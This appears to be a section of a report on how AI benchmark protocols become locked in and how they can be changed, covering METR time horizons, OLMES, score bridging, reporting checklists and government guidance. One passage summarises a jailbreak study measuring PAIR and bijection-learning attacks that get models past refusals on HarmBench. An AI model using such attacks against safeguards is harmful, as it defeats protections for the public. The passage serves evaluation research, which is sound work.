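By the four tests of lock-in, the 50% threshold is a convention that has not locked in. It is arbitrary as a standard of reliability, though not as a statistical choice. Holmes and Schmitt copied it without giving a new reason, but nobody appears to have counted how many other papers do the same. The choice of threshold can reverse close rankings and greatly changes how long a horizon seems, but it has had little effect on the estimated rate of progress.

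The 50% time horizon fails one test for an inherited threshold, which is that it persists despite a better option. A 99% horizon would be more useful for many purposes, but the tasks needed to measure it don't exist. METR already publishes the 80% horizon, and its code and raw data are public, so anyone can calculate the horizon at another percentage without rerunning a model. This removes most of the work that kept authors using the old protocol in the example of the dozen baselines.

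METR has also kept changing the method. METR (2026) announced the larger task set in January and said it expected to make more changes. It corrected its curves in March, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The tasks and human completion times are more likely to become locked in than the 50% threshold, because they are expensive to replace. Timing professionals on a week-long task costs a week's pay per person, and many attempts fail. METR's published series of time horizons ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not cover the strongest current models.

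## How can a protocol be changed without losing comparability?

METR can revise its time horizons without discarding the old ones because it keeps each model's results and can recalculate the horizons from them. Most authors who want to replace a faulty protocol have only the scores printed in other people's papers. Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

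### A standard with reasons attached

Yuling Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI wrote *OLMES* as a standard for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They first compared the ARC Challenge scores that six sources had published for the same models. Llama 2 7B's six scores ranged from 43.2 to 53.7. The gap between models also varied by source. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points on Hugging Face's leaderboard, but by 11 points in Meta's figures.

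Shared setups existed, including that leaderboard's, but their makers had not always explained their choices, and most developers used something else. Gu's team therefore fixed every setting and gave a reason for each. Two settings concern the scoring methods described earlier: separation, which scores each answer without showing the model the others, and options, which shows the model a lettered list of the answers.

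| Setting | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A random 1,000 from most sets with more than 1,500 | Choices such as prompt format usually affect scores more than extra questions would |
| Solved examples | The same five for each benchmark, picked by hand | More examples rarely change scores, and hand-picking keeps the correct letters balanced |
| Adjustment for answer length | Depends on the benchmark | In tests on 15 models, the chosen methods came within about a point of the best ones |
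| Answer format | Run both separation and options, then keep the higher score | Weak models can't use lettered options, and separation understates strong models |

The last rule is the most debatable. The evidence for it is good, since the eight weakest models scored close to chance with options on ARC Challenge, and Borchmann's results show how much separation understates strong ones. But it means two models' scores can come from different formats, as with Llama 2 7B's 54.2 from separation and Llama 2 13B's 67.3 from options. The mixture did little harm here, because Meta's figures use options for both models and show almost the same gap.

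### Who uses OLMES?

Nobody appears to have counted OLMES's users, but several recent papers have adopted it. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for nine benchmarks so that the results are "comparable to prior and future work". *Diffract* (2026), on adapting models to mathematics, also uses it. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents the training of a small model, uses OLMES to test an older model, OLMo 2 1B, and exactly reproduces its published score of 26.9% on the knowledge test MMLU. That score is close to guessing on four-option questions, so it is of little use for judging the model, but the exact match is a good sign that the software gives reproducible results.

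OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute, and *Diffract* also builds on it. Some of this adoption therefore comes from closely connected work, and wider use will be a harder test.

The name OLMES now covers more than the original standard, which left out tasks with free-form answers. The institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) fixes settings for many of these tasks, such as eight solved examples for GSM8K and 32 answers per problem for MATH-500. *Native Reasoning Models* reports using 15 solved examples on one benchmark and six on another, both standard settings in the OLMES software. A paper that says only "we used OLMES" may therefore leave readers unsure of the protocol, much as "25-shot ARC Challenge" did.

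### Bridging

A standard makes new scores comparable with each other but doesn't connect them to the old ones. Bridging connects the two by running a few systems under both protocols and publishing both scores. If the change in score is similar for all of them, readers can convert the scores of systems that nobody reran.

Suppose four systems get the scores below. The two right-hand columns show two possible outcomes under the new protocol.

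| System | Old protocol | New protocol, steady change | New protocol, uneven change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 53 | 58 |
| B | 66 | 58 | 52 |
| C | 70 | 62 | 69 |
| D | 76 | 67 | 61 |
| Average change | | −8 | −8 |

System E has an old score of 72 and can no longer be run. Subtracting the average change gives an estimated new score of 64 in both cases. The standard error of that estimate is about 1 point when the change is steady, but more than 8 points when it is uneven, so in the uneven case the estimate is almost useless. In that case the protocol interacts with the method, as in the model of rankings described earlier, and no single conversion works. If a bridging study published only the average change, readers could not tell which case they were in.

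Using a separate conversion for each kind of system might work where a single conversion fails. If A and C write out their reasoning and B and D don't, the average change is −1.5 for systems that do and −14.5 for systems that don't. E's score would then be about 70 or 58, depending on its kind. But with only two systems of each kind, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

The ARC Challenge scores collected for *OLMES* contain a real example. Both columns are "25-shot" results.

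| Model | Hugging Face, separation | Meta, options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 53.7 | +0.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | +8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | +18.4 |

Adding the average change of 9 points would put Llama 2 7B more than 8 points too high and Llama 3 8B about 9 too low. A straight line through the two Llama 2 models is no more accurate, predicting 69.4 for Llama 3 8B. The two organisations may have differed in more than the answer format, but anyone converting published scores would face the same uncertainty. For a change like this, the only safe option is to rerun every model that matters to the comparison.

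*OPEN-1B* did this on a small scale. The OLMo 2 report had published results for only five of the ten OLMES tasks, so *OPEN-1B* ran the older model on all ten, which was possible because anyone can download OLMo 2. When only the scoring rule changes, nobody needs to rerun the model if someone has saved its answers, as JailbreakBench does.

### Reporting a range of settings

Authors can also make their results easier to reuse by reporting them for many settings instead of one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose this for jailbreaks in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They tested two methods on 100 HarmBench requests. PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request to get past another's refusals, had nine settings, which combined three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. Bijection learning, which disguises requests in a code,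 had 36 settings.

They report the attack success rate of the best setting, the average rate across all settings, and "union coverage", the share of requests for which the attack succeeded in at least one setting.

| Method and target model | Best setting | Average | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
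| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Union coverage is 18 to 33 percentage points higher than coverage under the best setting. A developer who looked only at the best setting would miss many requests that an attacker could get answered by trying the others.

Trying more settings also means making more attempts, and the extra attempts alone could explain the whole gap. If each of the 36 settings had an independent 2.7% chance of success on every request to Llama 3.1 8B, at least one would succeed on about 63% of the requests, which is more than the observed 43%. The gap therefore does not prove that different settings suit different requests. A fairer comparison would run the best setting 36 times on each request.

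Maple and colleagues also propose a measure of how unusual the best setting is:

(best rate − average rate) / best rate

For PAIR on Mistral 7B this is (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.42. The result depends heavily on which settings go into the average. Counting only the three-round versions, which an attacker would prefer, raises the average to 59% and lowers the measure to 0.14. Authors would need to agree on which settings to include before comparing this number between papers, and the agreed set could become another inherited convention.

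The full list of success rates is more useful than either summary, because a later author can look up the setting that matches a new experiment. Reporting it adds little work for a method's inventors because, as Maple and colleagues argue, anyone who names a best setting must already have tried the others. But a later author who uses bijection learning as a baseline would have to collect 3,600 answers per model instead of 100.

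### What papers leave out

Bridging and matching settings both require the original paper to describe its protocol. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. A language model extracted the details, and two people labelled a sample to check the extraction. Full texts were available for about a quarter of the papers, with medicine over-represented.

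Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation, which matters because companies may update a model without changing its name. Of the 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Across all papers, 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied to their model, although the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

The missing dates also weakened the audit's main finding, that papers test outdated models. Where a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. On that assumption, the typical paper's best model scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch AI's index of general capability than the strongest model then available. Among the 746 papers with usable dates, the gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, but a sentence about dates in each of the others would have shown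 the actual gap.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items take about two sentences to report: the exact model version, the kind of capability claim the paper makes, and whether reasoning was on. They want journals to require these items and plan to repeat the audit in 2028. They acknowledge that the repeat could show whether reporting had improved, but not whether the checklist caused the improvement.

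A voluntary checklist may not achieve much. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, observe that researchers have rarely taken up forms they must fill in by hand. Their alternative is software that collects published details automatically. When they applied it to about 100,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Software can expose such gaps but can't fill them, so having journals enforce reporting seems more promising than another optional form, particularly for items that take only a sentence.

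### Official guidance

Governments have begun to offer advice, all of it voluntary so far. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft guide in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

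The Network's most useful distinction is between producing answers and scoring them. The Network says scoring should always be the same for every model in a comparison, but prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. That is sensible, but two evaluators could follow the guide faithfully and still publish scores that aren't comparable, so they need to state whether they were measuring best performance.

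The guide also recommends numbering each version of an evaluation, with a new major number for a significant design change, and keeping full records of questions, answers and settings. With such records, many later changes to the scoring rule would take almost no extra work. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that version numbers address. Several versions of Iris, a famous set of flower measurements, circulated for years under one name, so published scores on it may not be comparable.

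Publishing a corrected version of a dataset doesn't always get researchers to switch to it. The German Credit dataset, released in 1994, came with wrong descriptions for eight of its variables. A researcher donated a corrected version in 2019, but Longjohn and colleagues report that the original has nonetheless been widely used. The errors probably matter less for accuracy scores than for claims about which customers are bad risks.

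The Network's guide excludes tests of refusals and of AI agents, where many of the worst mismatches described earlier occur. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, addresses part of that gap. It recommends that developers report how well their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, how easily users can bypass them, and how often they block harmless requests. They would report these results separately for each major way of offering a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms.

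This would clearly improve on each company designing its own tests, but it is still a proposal. Its preliminary idea of combining results into "safeguard levels" would also bring back the problem of fixed thresholds, which a score can cross merely because the protocol changed.

### Would a standard become the next lock-in?

All these standards may create new conventions with more authority than the old ones. RobustBench solved the problem of weak attacks but, in doing so, made the 8/255 perturbation limit harder to change. OLMES gives reasons for its choices, which helps later researchers who read them see when a choice has stopped making sense.

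The Network's guide suggests using 70 to 80% of a benchmark's questions to tune prompts and 20 to 30% for the final score. It adds in a footnote that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the final score would rest on only 20 to 30 questions and have a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. Evaluators could easily copy the percentages without the footnote, just as later users of point adjustment forgot its condition about delay.

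Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that when one way of judging research dominates, ideas that do badly on it disappear before anyone discovers what they are good for. Around 2000, for example, a rival method, the support vector machine, did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and researchers turned away from neural networks, which later transformed the field. A new method also has to compete with baselines that have had years of tuning.

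One proposed remedy is to keep benchmarks but use several evaluation regimes side by side, set aside venues for work that can't be compared with existing methods, and provide funding over longer periods. Its proponents think this matters especially for safety, because people have to decide what counts as safe before anyone can measure it.

The historical argument is suggestive but selective, because we remember the neglected ideas that eventually succeeded and not the many that deserved neglect. Benchmarks also helped neural networks return, since the networks' victory on ImageNet in 2012 convinced many researchers. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually vindicated neural translation too, and claim only that benchmarks delayed it.

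Having several regimes would also give authors more chances to pick the one that favors their method, which shared benchmarks were meant to prevent. Using several seems most workable if each regime fixes its protocol in advance and researchers test a few of the same systems under all of them. The results would show where the regimes disagree, even if no formula could convert scores from one regime to another.

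### Who would pay?

Bridging makes a switch cheaper, but not worthwhile for the first author. In the earlier example, rerunning all twelve baselines cost $6,000. Rerunning four would cost $2,000, so if the conversion worked, the field would be ahead from the third paper instead of the seventh. But the first author would still spend $2,000 for a benefit of $1,000.

A benchmark's maintainers are well placed to do the reruns because they can do them once for everyone and publish the results with the new version, but they would need funding. Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access to commercial models, and warn that otherwise only a few well-funded laboratories with industry ties will be able to test the best models. They don't estimate how much this funding would cost or what effect it would have.

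Public bodies could run the tests themselves. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images and text, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An organisation that runs every model under its own protocol could rerun some of them whenever the protocol changes, though PYMNTS doesn't report that NIST plans to do this.

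Developers can most easily afford to rerun their own models, but outsiders would often have nothing to check the results against. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences will come from different protocols and some from mistakes, and someone other than the developer has to run the model to tell which. Maintainers also need to run their bridging systems under a new protocol before companies withdraw the old models.
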